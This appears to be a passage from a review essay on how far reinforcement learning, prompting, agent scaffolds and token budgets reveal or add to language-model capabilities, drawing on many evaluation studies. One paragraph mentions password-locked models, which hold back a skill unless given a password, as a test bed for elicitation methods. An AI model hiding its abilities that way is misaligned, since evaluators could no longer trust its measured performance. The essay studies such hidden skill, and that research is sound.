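With no combinations to learn from, the model could do each operation perfectly but never received a reward for combining them. With 100 combinations, reinforcement learning improved both measures a lot, which looks like a growing ability. With 300, most of the gain was on the first try, as Yue and colleagues would expect. So the same training can look like teaching or elicitation, depending on where the model starts.

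Another model in the experiment, Gemma-3-1B, failed every test problem in 64 tries before reinforcement learning but succeeded 48 per cent of the time afterwards. Qu found that before this training the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, so it could already solve combinations, but too rarely for the test to detect. Those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

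The stage at which reinforcement learning begins may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to models that were still partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. But 32 tries may be too few to show whether reinforcement learning taught new skills, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than that to catch up with the trained ones.

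All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The companies themselves describe the training as teaching. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan was arguing against relying on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, as a limit on AI development. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives its figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

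This is good evidence that later training matters a great deal for frontier models. But we can't infer from it whether the base model behind o1 could have solved the same problems in 1,000 tries, because two models with the same loss can differ in what they do on the first attempt.

If the base model can match the trained model within a practical number of tries, and a program can pick out the right answer, then reinforcement learning has made the skill more convenient to use but hasn't expanded what the user can do. When nobody can pick out the right answer, a success that comes once in 1,000 tries is nearly useless, so in practice only training can make that latent skill available.

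### Training a model on its own answers

We can also test for latent skill by training a model without correct answers. If it improves just as much as it does with them, it can't have learned much from the answers.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with tasks such as judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Their program starts by giving random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and then labels more one at a time. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. The labels would also be easy to predict if every solution were marked "correct", so the program penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same question. It can also change earlier labels. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

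This worked as well as training on the true labels for judging mathematics and recognising common misconceptions. Prompting the same models without examples had often done no better than chance. In another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as with true labels, while human annotators reached about 60. Human labels would have taught this skill poorly, so the model must have got most of it from pre-training.

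Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method should fail, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, which is reassuring because nothing in the model could have revealed an arbitrary preference. The result also separates knowing how to do a task from knowing which task somebody wants done, a distinction that a small EDL doesn't capture.

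The method gets some outside help, since people choose the task and write the rules against contradictions. Most of the tests also involved judging answers, and a model may recognise a good proof without being able to write one. Wen and colleagues partly tested this by using the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

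### Reading a model's internal states

A model may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. As it reads a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal or hidden states. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the request from these numbers.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. On 920 test requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94 per cent of the time. The model itself, prompted with definitions and four examples, got all three right 68 per cent of the time. Three other models showed similar gaps.

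The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four. The probes may have learned the task themselves, using the models' internal states as little more than a convenient description of the text, so their results don't show that the models already had the answers and failed to express them.

Choo and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. They trained other classifiers on the same 1,600 requests without access to the four models' internal states. These classifiers reached 83 to 86 per cent, well above the prompted model. Llama's probes beat the best of them by about 8 points, compared with 26 points over the prompted model. The probes may also have learned some of the researchers' conventions. For example, a request to find a hotel doesn't count as asking for a change, even if the user obviously means to book one.

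The internal states seem to add information. On requests with misleading wording, Llama's probes got all three labels right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for the text classifiers. But 60 is far below 94, so the probes relied partly on surface cues. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might have closed the gap, and that they didn't test whether the models use this information when they choose tools. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model to state the labels, using the same 1,600 examples. If the model needed only a few of them to match the probe, the case for a latent skill would be much stronger.

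### What would settle the question

In the most useful experiments, researchers would control the models' whole training history. For example, they could train two models from scratch, leave everything relevant to a skill out of one model's data, and then fine-tune both on the same examples. A good measure should detect a latent skill only in the model that had seen the relevant data. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation techniques on password-locked models, where the skill is certainly present. Researchers need just as many cases where the skill is certainly absent, because a measure that always gave a positive result would be right about every password-locked model.

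For reinforcement learning, the two sides would first have to agree on how many tries the base model gets. Otherwise either side could win the argument by changing that number, since even random typing would eventually produce a proof. They might count a skill as latent if the base model reaches a sound solution at least once in 1,000 tries. Researchers could then train a large model for much longer than in the experiments so far and test it on long problems written after its training data was collected. If it reliably solved many problems its base model never solved, reinforcement learning would have taught it something by that standard. Only the developers of the leading commercial models can run this test on them, because outsiders don't have the base versions.

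## How much can wording and examples recover?

Any user can rewrite a prompt, including the many who can't retrain the model. The prompt specifies the task and can supply facts the model lacks. It also affects what the model writes before its answer, which matters because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and then uses its own output, along with the prompt, as input for the next one. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must solve the whole problem within that fixed amount, but if it writes out some working first, it can use each result in the next step.

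### The same problem with and without working

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water and spills one litre of it while pouring the rest into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the resulting 24 litres?

Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, began with its answer, 16 litres. Mathstral, a model of similar size trained for mathematics, worked towards its answer in steps like these:

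1. After the spill, 10 − 1 = 9 litres of orange drink remain.
2. They contain 2/3 × 9 = 6 litres of water.
3. The pineapple drink contains 3/5 × 15 = 9 litres of water.
4. The total is 6 + 9 = 15 litres.

Sixteen is close to the total we get by forgetting the spill (6⅔ + 9 = 15⅔), though the output doesn't show whether that was the cause. Llama then explained its answer and reached the correct total of 15 along the way, but it subtracted the spilled litre again and ended up back at 16. Reasoning written after an answer helps only if the model then corrects the answer.

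Both models had received only the problem, which the researchers picked to show the contrast. Llama sometimes writes good solutions without help, but starting its answers with "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 67.3 to 81.4 per cent. It could evidently solve many problems that it got wrong when given only the question.

### How the techniques developed

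OpenAI researchers popularised few-shot prompting in 2020, when they introduced GPT-3. A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the real question. For instance, a user who wants a French translation might give two English sentences with their French versions and then a third English sentence alone, and the model continues the pattern by translating it. Examples often helped larger models more, according to a survey of such claims by Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*.

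In 2022, Wei and colleagues added intermediate steps to the examples and called this chain-of-thought prompting. It helped only models with about 100 billion parameters, and it made most models with fewer than 10 billion worse. The same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the single sentence "Let's think step by step", which also helped larger models more. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this sentence often helped less than examples written for the task, but users did not have to write new examples for each task.

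The size limit has since fallen a long way. Llama gained 14 points from the sentence with only 8 billion parameters.

### After models learned to reason unprompted

Because of their training, many models now write out their steps without any instruction. Pushkin and colleagues measured how much a prompt could still add for three small models. These are their scores on GSM8K:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathstral 7B |
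|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 67.3% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 81.4% | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| Eight worked examples and format instructions | 79.3% | 82.7% | 74.2% |

The worked examples raised Llama's score but lowered Mathstral's by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples hurt Mathstral's performance by imposing a style and format different from its own. Mathstral scored 83.3 per cent with eight examples it had generated itself, which supports their explanation. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that for strong models, worked examples mainly set the output format and don't improve the reasoning.

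More elaborate techniques don't seem to do much better than asking the model to work step by step. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests. For models without built-in reasoning, five techniques raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference between them. For models that already reasoned, none of the eight produced a significant gain. Turning on built-in reasoning sometimes helped far more, adding 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

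All such estimates depend on what we compare the reasoning with. Researchers usually ask the model for the answer alone, but many models reason anyway, so the baseline includes some of the reasoning it is meant to exclude. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. To get a cleaner comparison, the team wrote the opening of the final answer and stopped the model at most 16 tokens later.

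For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, the measured benefit of step-by-step prompting depended heavily on the baseline. On competition mathematics, this prompting added 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, but 16.0 points over forcing an immediate answer. When asked for the answer alone, the model still replied at length to 79 per cent of the questions. If those replies already had the full benefit of reasoning, step-by-step prompting could help only on the other 21 per cent. The expected gain would then be 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

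Written reasoning therefore still helps Qwen4-Max a great deal, but users gain little by asking for it because the model usually does it anyway. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

Examples meant to help can also suppress reasoning. Ariel and colleagues showed the 29 models five solved problems, with answers but no working, before each GSM8K question. When the models could answer at any length, the examples lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points. The share of long answers fell from 44 to 4 per cent, so the models seem to have imitated the short answers and stopped reasoning. When the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

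Asking a model to reason step by step can also lower its accuracy. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75 per cent without a step-by-step prompt, adding one lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, though the effect varied widely. Selecting models for high initial scores probably exaggerates the drop a little, because some of those scores will have been lucky.

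Prompting advice for one model may not work on the next. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested several techniques on 218 Python programming tasks. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the gains from structured prompts shrank or turned into losses, but Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from examples. These models are all old now, so the results are weak evidence of which techniques work today.

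### Changes that shouldn't matter

Sclar and colleagues drew attention in 2023 to how sensitive models are to features of a prompt unrelated to the task, such as formatting. Preet and colleagues cite research in which changing the formatting shifted accuracy by tens of points.

Tone can have effects of this size on single questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o a set of very hard science questions, repeating each one 100 times with each wording. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" shifted accuracy on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points, but the shifts went in both directions and cancelled out over the whole test. Removing instructions about the answer's format lowered scores more consistently.

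With 100 runs per wording, a difference of 60 points is far too large to be chance, but the person typing the question still can't use it. Suppose the polite wording succeeds 80 per cent of the time on one question and 20 per cent on another, while the commanding wording does the reverse. Each averages 50 per cent. Always picking the better wording would raise the average to 80 per cent, but the user would need some way to tell which answers were right. A tester who reports the best wording for each question can therefore report a score that no user could reach.

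Some of the sensitivity to wording arises because wording can turn a model's reasoning on or off. This was the main reason wording mattered when Ariel and colleagues tried several versions of the sentence that asks for a final answer. In some models, the share of long answers varied a lot between versions, and in all of these models accuracy rose with that share. When the researchers forced immediate answers, average accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent across all versions. If reasoning explains the effect of wording more widely, models that always reason should be less sensitive to how users phrase a request.

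### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent current models are on easy questions. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They made three variants of each task by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, which gave 544 questions in total. They put each question to 18 models six times, without tools or a system prompt.

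The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a task right on four runs each, 16 correct answers in all. On this measure they averaged 86 per cent, with scores from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The measure is harsh, because a single failure in 24 runs cuts the score for the whole task from 100 to 33 per cent. The researchers run each of the task's four versions six times, then calculate what share of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure. If one run fails, only five sets contain no failure, so that version scores a third. They then multiply the four versions' scores to get the score for the task.

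Even so, the top models get all 16 answers right more often than their single-try accuracy might suggest. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would do so only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because failures cluster. Strong models get all four versions of most tasks right every time, and when they do fail on a task, they usually fail on only one version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on one try and 97.9 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so asking it the same question again barely helps.

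Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely lack the underlying skill, because they solve at least one version of nearly every task. But the versions are different questions, sometimes with different pictures and different answers, so success on one doesn't show that a user could have fixed a failure on another by rephrasing the question. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one spatial reasoning task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and did much better on the other three, so that version may simply be harder.

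Most of the remaining errors look hard to fix by prompting. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and more reasoning helped little with those. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent for vision. A better prompt seems more likely to help with another 8 per cent of wrong answers, in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A user who knows about the change can point it out.

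These results exaggerate how often models fail at everyday questions, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8 per cent of the original versions right on a single attempt, and nobody measured how they would do on 16 attempts in a row.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

The questions in Humanity's First Exam are complete, but people often explain what they want a little at a time. In 2025, Laban and colleagues compared giving a full request in one message with splitting the same information over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports a loss from splitting of about 30 per cent for all the models they tested.

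That paper argues that the models had enough ability but misread what the user meant. An early message leaves something out, the model makes an assumption, and the experiment's simulated user never corrects it. When a program rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clearer, much of the lost performance came back.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) also found that models did worse when a request was split up, both when they answered from memory and when they could retrieve documents. The models that scored highest on complete requests weren't always the ones that handled split requests best, and a very capable model could lose its whole advantage.

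Two further tests found lower scores later in a conversation but can't show that the conversation was the cause. On real patients' threads in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. Patients' follow-up questions may just be harder to answer. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups, but the grading model didn't see the evidence the agent had gathered earlier in the conversation, which may have affected the later scores. Laban and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because the information was the same in both conditions.

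If a conversation has gone wrong, a user can collect everything into one message and start again. This takes no special knowledge of models, but the user must know by then what they want.

Developers may be able to remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes further training that largely closed the gap in several models. Its only supervision came from the models' own behaviour when they received the whole request at once. This is good evidence that the skill was latent, for the same reason as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

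### Could a prompt replace fine-tuning?

A prompt can contain thousands of examples, so perhaps it could do everything that fine-tuning does. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, presents a theorem to this effect for supervised fine-tuning. Let P_fine(y | x) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives output y for input x, and let P_base(y | x, T) be the base model's probability when it uses a prompting technique T. Then for any error ε above zero, there is a technique T, with enough examples, such that for every input x

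TV(P_base(y | x, T), P_fine(y | x)) ≤ ε.

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of outputs. For typical tasks, Sharma expects the error to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

The theorem assumes that the base model has unlimited context and computation, and that whoever writes the prompt has the fine-tuning data. It also assumes that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can compute anything a computer program can if it has unlimited resources.

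Sharma's proof then goes as follows. Fine-tuning is a finite calculation, so some program could compute the fine-tuned model's output, and the base model can carry out any program. If its prompt contains the fine-tuning examples, the base model can infer which function to imitate, and its error shrinks with more examples.

The second step is doubtful. Some transformers can carry out any program, but a particular trained one may not be able to. A transformer with random weights would gain little from any prompt, although enough training could teach it a great deal. So the argument works only if the base model is also extremely good at learning from examples in its prompt, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. Sharma's bounds for limited numbers of examples include an extra error term for imperfect learning from the prompt, which Sharma assumes is small.

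Real users don't meet the other assumptions either. Developers seldom publish their fine-tuning data, and a model's context is limited. In Sharma's worst-case calculation for text generation, matching the fine-tuned model's next token in 100 different contexts takes about 4.6 billion samples, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an error of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure. Even at one token per sample, that is 4,600 times as many samples as a million-token context can hold.

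Simple classification needs far fewer examples, perhaps 500. Sharma suggests that for sorting customer support requests, 30 well-chosen examples could nearly match fine-tuning on 50,000, but leaves tests on standard benchmarks to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which produces much of the skill of current models. A prompt with billions of examples would arguably teach the model rather than bring out a latent capability.

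### What would settle how much prompting skill matters

We know little about whether prompting advice helps with the newest models. Preet and colleagues gave the commercial reasoning models only the direct prompt, and Rudyk and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-4o. Kelly and colleagues tested current models but didn't try to improve their answers with prompting techniques.

A better experiment would start with real user messages to a current flagship model. An expert would write two new versions of each message. The first would change only the wording and order, and the second would also add relevant facts that the user knew but had left out. Researchers would run all three versions many times, and graders would score the answers without knowing which version produced them. The experts would choose their methods on one set of tasks and then apply them to another, so that lucky prompts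 would not inflate the results.

If better wording alone added 10 or 20 points, it would be worth teaching people how to phrase requests. If it added only one or two points while supplying missing facts added 20, prompting skill would mostly be knowing what to tell the model. A product could then ask for those facts, and users wouldn't need to learn any techniques.

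## How much do tools, agent programs and larger budgets add?

A model can't solve some problems on its own, however well the user describes them. A model that can't run code can't test the program it writes, and one that must answer immediately can't spend hours looking for a bug. Tools, agent programs and larger token budgets remove these limits without changing the model's weights.

### How an agent works

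Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a website that shows the wrong date. The scaffold repeats four steps:

1. It puts together a text for the model, containing its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a history of the work so far.
2. The model reads this text and writes its next action, such as a command that searches the code for dates.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the history.
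4. The scaffold stops if the model has submitted its work or the budget has run out. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold in much the same way, as three procedures that build the text, carry out the action and decide when to stop. Researchers call the simplest version of this loop ReAct. More elaborate scaffolds add a planning stage or run extra copies of the model to suggest and rate actions.

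The loop uses a lot of tokens because the model rereads the whole history at every step. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up p tokens and each step adds d tokens to the history, then n steps require about

np + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. With p = 5,000, d = 1,000 and n = 100, that is about 5.5 million tokens, although the history never grows beyond 100,000. (Providers usually charge less for text the model has just read, so the bill rises more slowly than the count.) *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model needs for a typical single-round reasoning problem.

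When the history gets too long for the model to read, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary that the model writes. This is called compaction, and it lets a run continue for tens of millions of tokens.

### One long run or several short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or divide them among ten. In a single long run, the agent can notice its mistakes and build on earlier work. Separate runs all start afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but somebody has to choose among the results.

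Whether one long run or several short ones works better depends on the task. If a repair takes at least 3 million tokens of work, ten runs of 1 million will all fail, while one run of 10 million may succeed. But if a puzzle takes only 50,000 tokens, and the model finds the right approach in 30 per cent of runs and otherwise persists with a wrong one, ten short runs have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 30 per cent for one long run.

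McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for six models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the full paper behind AISI's budget study. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one succeeded.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs, same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
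| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Ten runs look better on every test, but the successful run is much easier to recognise in software than in health advice. On the last three tests, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget was close to the largest the researchers tried, because each short run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from fresh starts, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did better with one long run.

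Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* why many short runs can't simply replace a long one. Successful runs on a given task tend to need a similar number of tokens, so a budget far below that number is nearly useless no matter how many times the user retries.

### What early scaffolds added

In a 2024 experiment, METR gave agents 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a broken one and answering hard science questions. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5 per cent of them before post-training, while the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 per cent with the same scaffold.

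METR then improved the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and reading images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose 8 points to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The contrast between 25 points and 8 is probably a little exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which might have done better with more effort. It also chose tasks of about the right difficulty for its agents, which can magnify differences between them. METR reported less prominently that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its basic one with the same model. This may matter more to users, because adding software around a model can easily make it perform worse.

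Epoch AI's 2023 study, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, gave a much higher estimate of how much such techniques help. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the estimated factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. For example, if a search tool raises a model's score from 40 to 50 per cent, and reaching 50 without the tool would have taken five times as much training computation, the gain is 5.

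Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

A gain of 20 doesn't make the small model as useful as the large one, because a calculator helps only with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. Some techniques were also expensive. For example, generating 100 solutions and having a verifier choose one made each answer cost about 200 times as much.

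The estimate is compatible with METR's result. The estimate's list of techniques includes fine-tuning models to follow instructions, so OpenAI's 25-point improvement is the kind of gain it describes. Developers have since trained their models to use tools and to reason step by step, which leaves less for users to add.

### Do better scaffolds still help?

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, their coding scaffolds for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested whether using its own plainer scaffolds was lowering its results. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

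METR checked whether chance could explain the differences between agent programs by recalculating the results on many random resamples. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code outperformed the simple ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex outperformed Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

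This seems to contradict the experience of many programmers, but a scaffold can be very helpful to a person without extending what the model does by itself. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay criticising METR's methods, attributes much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. Programmers usually check an agent's work and redirect it, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user.

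The choice of scaffold may affect the cost of running a model more than its success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

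The 40-fold figure looks too high. With one of the models, the scaffold that used the fewest tokens reportedly took 28,142 per solved task and succeeded about half the time, so it used roughly 13,000 or 14,000 tokens per attempt. Its attempts averaged 18 turns, so each turn would have used fewer than 800 tokens, including the history and instructions. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, which may explain much of the gap.

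Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repairs, and reran the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13 per cent of outcomes, as did switching scaffolds, while switching models changed 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, and 38 in OpenCode.

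Individual tools made little difference either. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a year-old release. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Among these three well-made scaffolds, the choice of scaffold no longer seems to matter as much as the choice of model, although Epoch AI had said it did on this test.

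Some combinations of model and scaffold still perform poorly. With one small model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it stopped when a response hit the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With a different model, OpenCode led the minimal scaffold by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10 per cent more than the cheapest with one model and about four times as much with another.

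*SciWorkBench* (2026) compared Claude Code with Codex on scientific work and also found that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. A user therefore can't assume that the best scaffold for one model will suit another.

The strongest evidence for large effects is Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. On its harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in a ReAct loop and 84 per cent in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. Opus gained more on these questions than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

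Much of the 28-point difference may come from something other than planning or rating. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. A third scaffold with the same search tool and editor simply wrote a plan and carried it out, and it helped Opus about as much as the more elaborate one. The 28-point figure also excludes attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service, and counting those as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning to save money, so the planning stages may have supplied thinking that the models would normally do themselves.

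Starace is right that better models won't necessarily make scaffolds irrelevant. A model that can carry out long plans may gain more from a good planner or search tool than one that fails at the first step. But the experiment doesn't show that a current model with reasoning turned on gains close to 28 points.

Public leaderboards show large differences too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9 per cent on TerminalBench in a minimal scaffold and 49.6 per cent in Codex. Different teams submitted these results, perhaps with different settings, and setup alone can change a score greatly. In one experiment that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a crude connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

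### What a larger budget adds

The evidence for larger budgets is stronger. In its July 2026 study, AISI tested agents on seven sets of tasks and tracked their scores as they used more tokens. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent on software tasks and about 22 per cent on mathematics and academic questions, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. For about 8 per cent of the narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

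The full paper seems less impressed by the software results. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond usual testing budgets added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.3 on TerminalBench, compared with about 12 on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. However, they were comparing very different increases. The most generous existing tests of SWE-Bench Pro already allow about 16 million tokens, so the new limit of 30 million didn't even double the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the budget rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, almost 80 times as much. (The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it rests on 12 problems.)

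These gains came from more than extra thinking time. The agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the researchers gave credit if any was correct. In half the runs, the agents also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who asks an expert question usually can't tell the model that its answer is wrong, and has to rely on the one it settles on. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct repair kept it.

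On HealthBench, an agent has no way to check its work. The model replies to a conversation about health, with no code to run or source to consult, and a grader scores the reply against a list of points written by doctors. Without feedback, every run ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. The models seem to have written down what they knew early on. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grader or the scaffold might also explain the repetition, so a model with access to medical references might keep improving for longer.

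Newer models gain more from large budgets mainly because they can do harder tasks and succeed more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models tended to stop improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models also often need fewer tokens for a given task, but this improvement is less consistent. AISI reports that newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

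Token budgets strongly affect estimates of progress. AISI calculated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete cybersecurity tasks about two hours long 80 per cent of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the larger budget also made the trend in task length about 60 per cent steeper.

AISI also measured how closely the tokens an agent needs follow the time a skilled person takes. It compared the two across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, using the cheapest successful run for each. The results roughly fit a power law,

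tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵃ,

with a between 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if a is 0.7, it needs about 62 per cent more. AISI also gives some round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the formula implies, so they are best treated as rough orders of magnitude. Individual tasks vary widely as well.

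The relation helps explain AISI's results on a simulated company network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that performance would probably keep improving with budgets above 100 million tokens.

### Why the results seem to conflict

METR's 2024 agents stopped improving before using 500,000 tokens, while AISI's recent ones were still improving at 50 million. Newer models and compaction explain part of the difference, but METR's 2026 test of Opus 4.5 found almost no benefit from quadrupling the budget.

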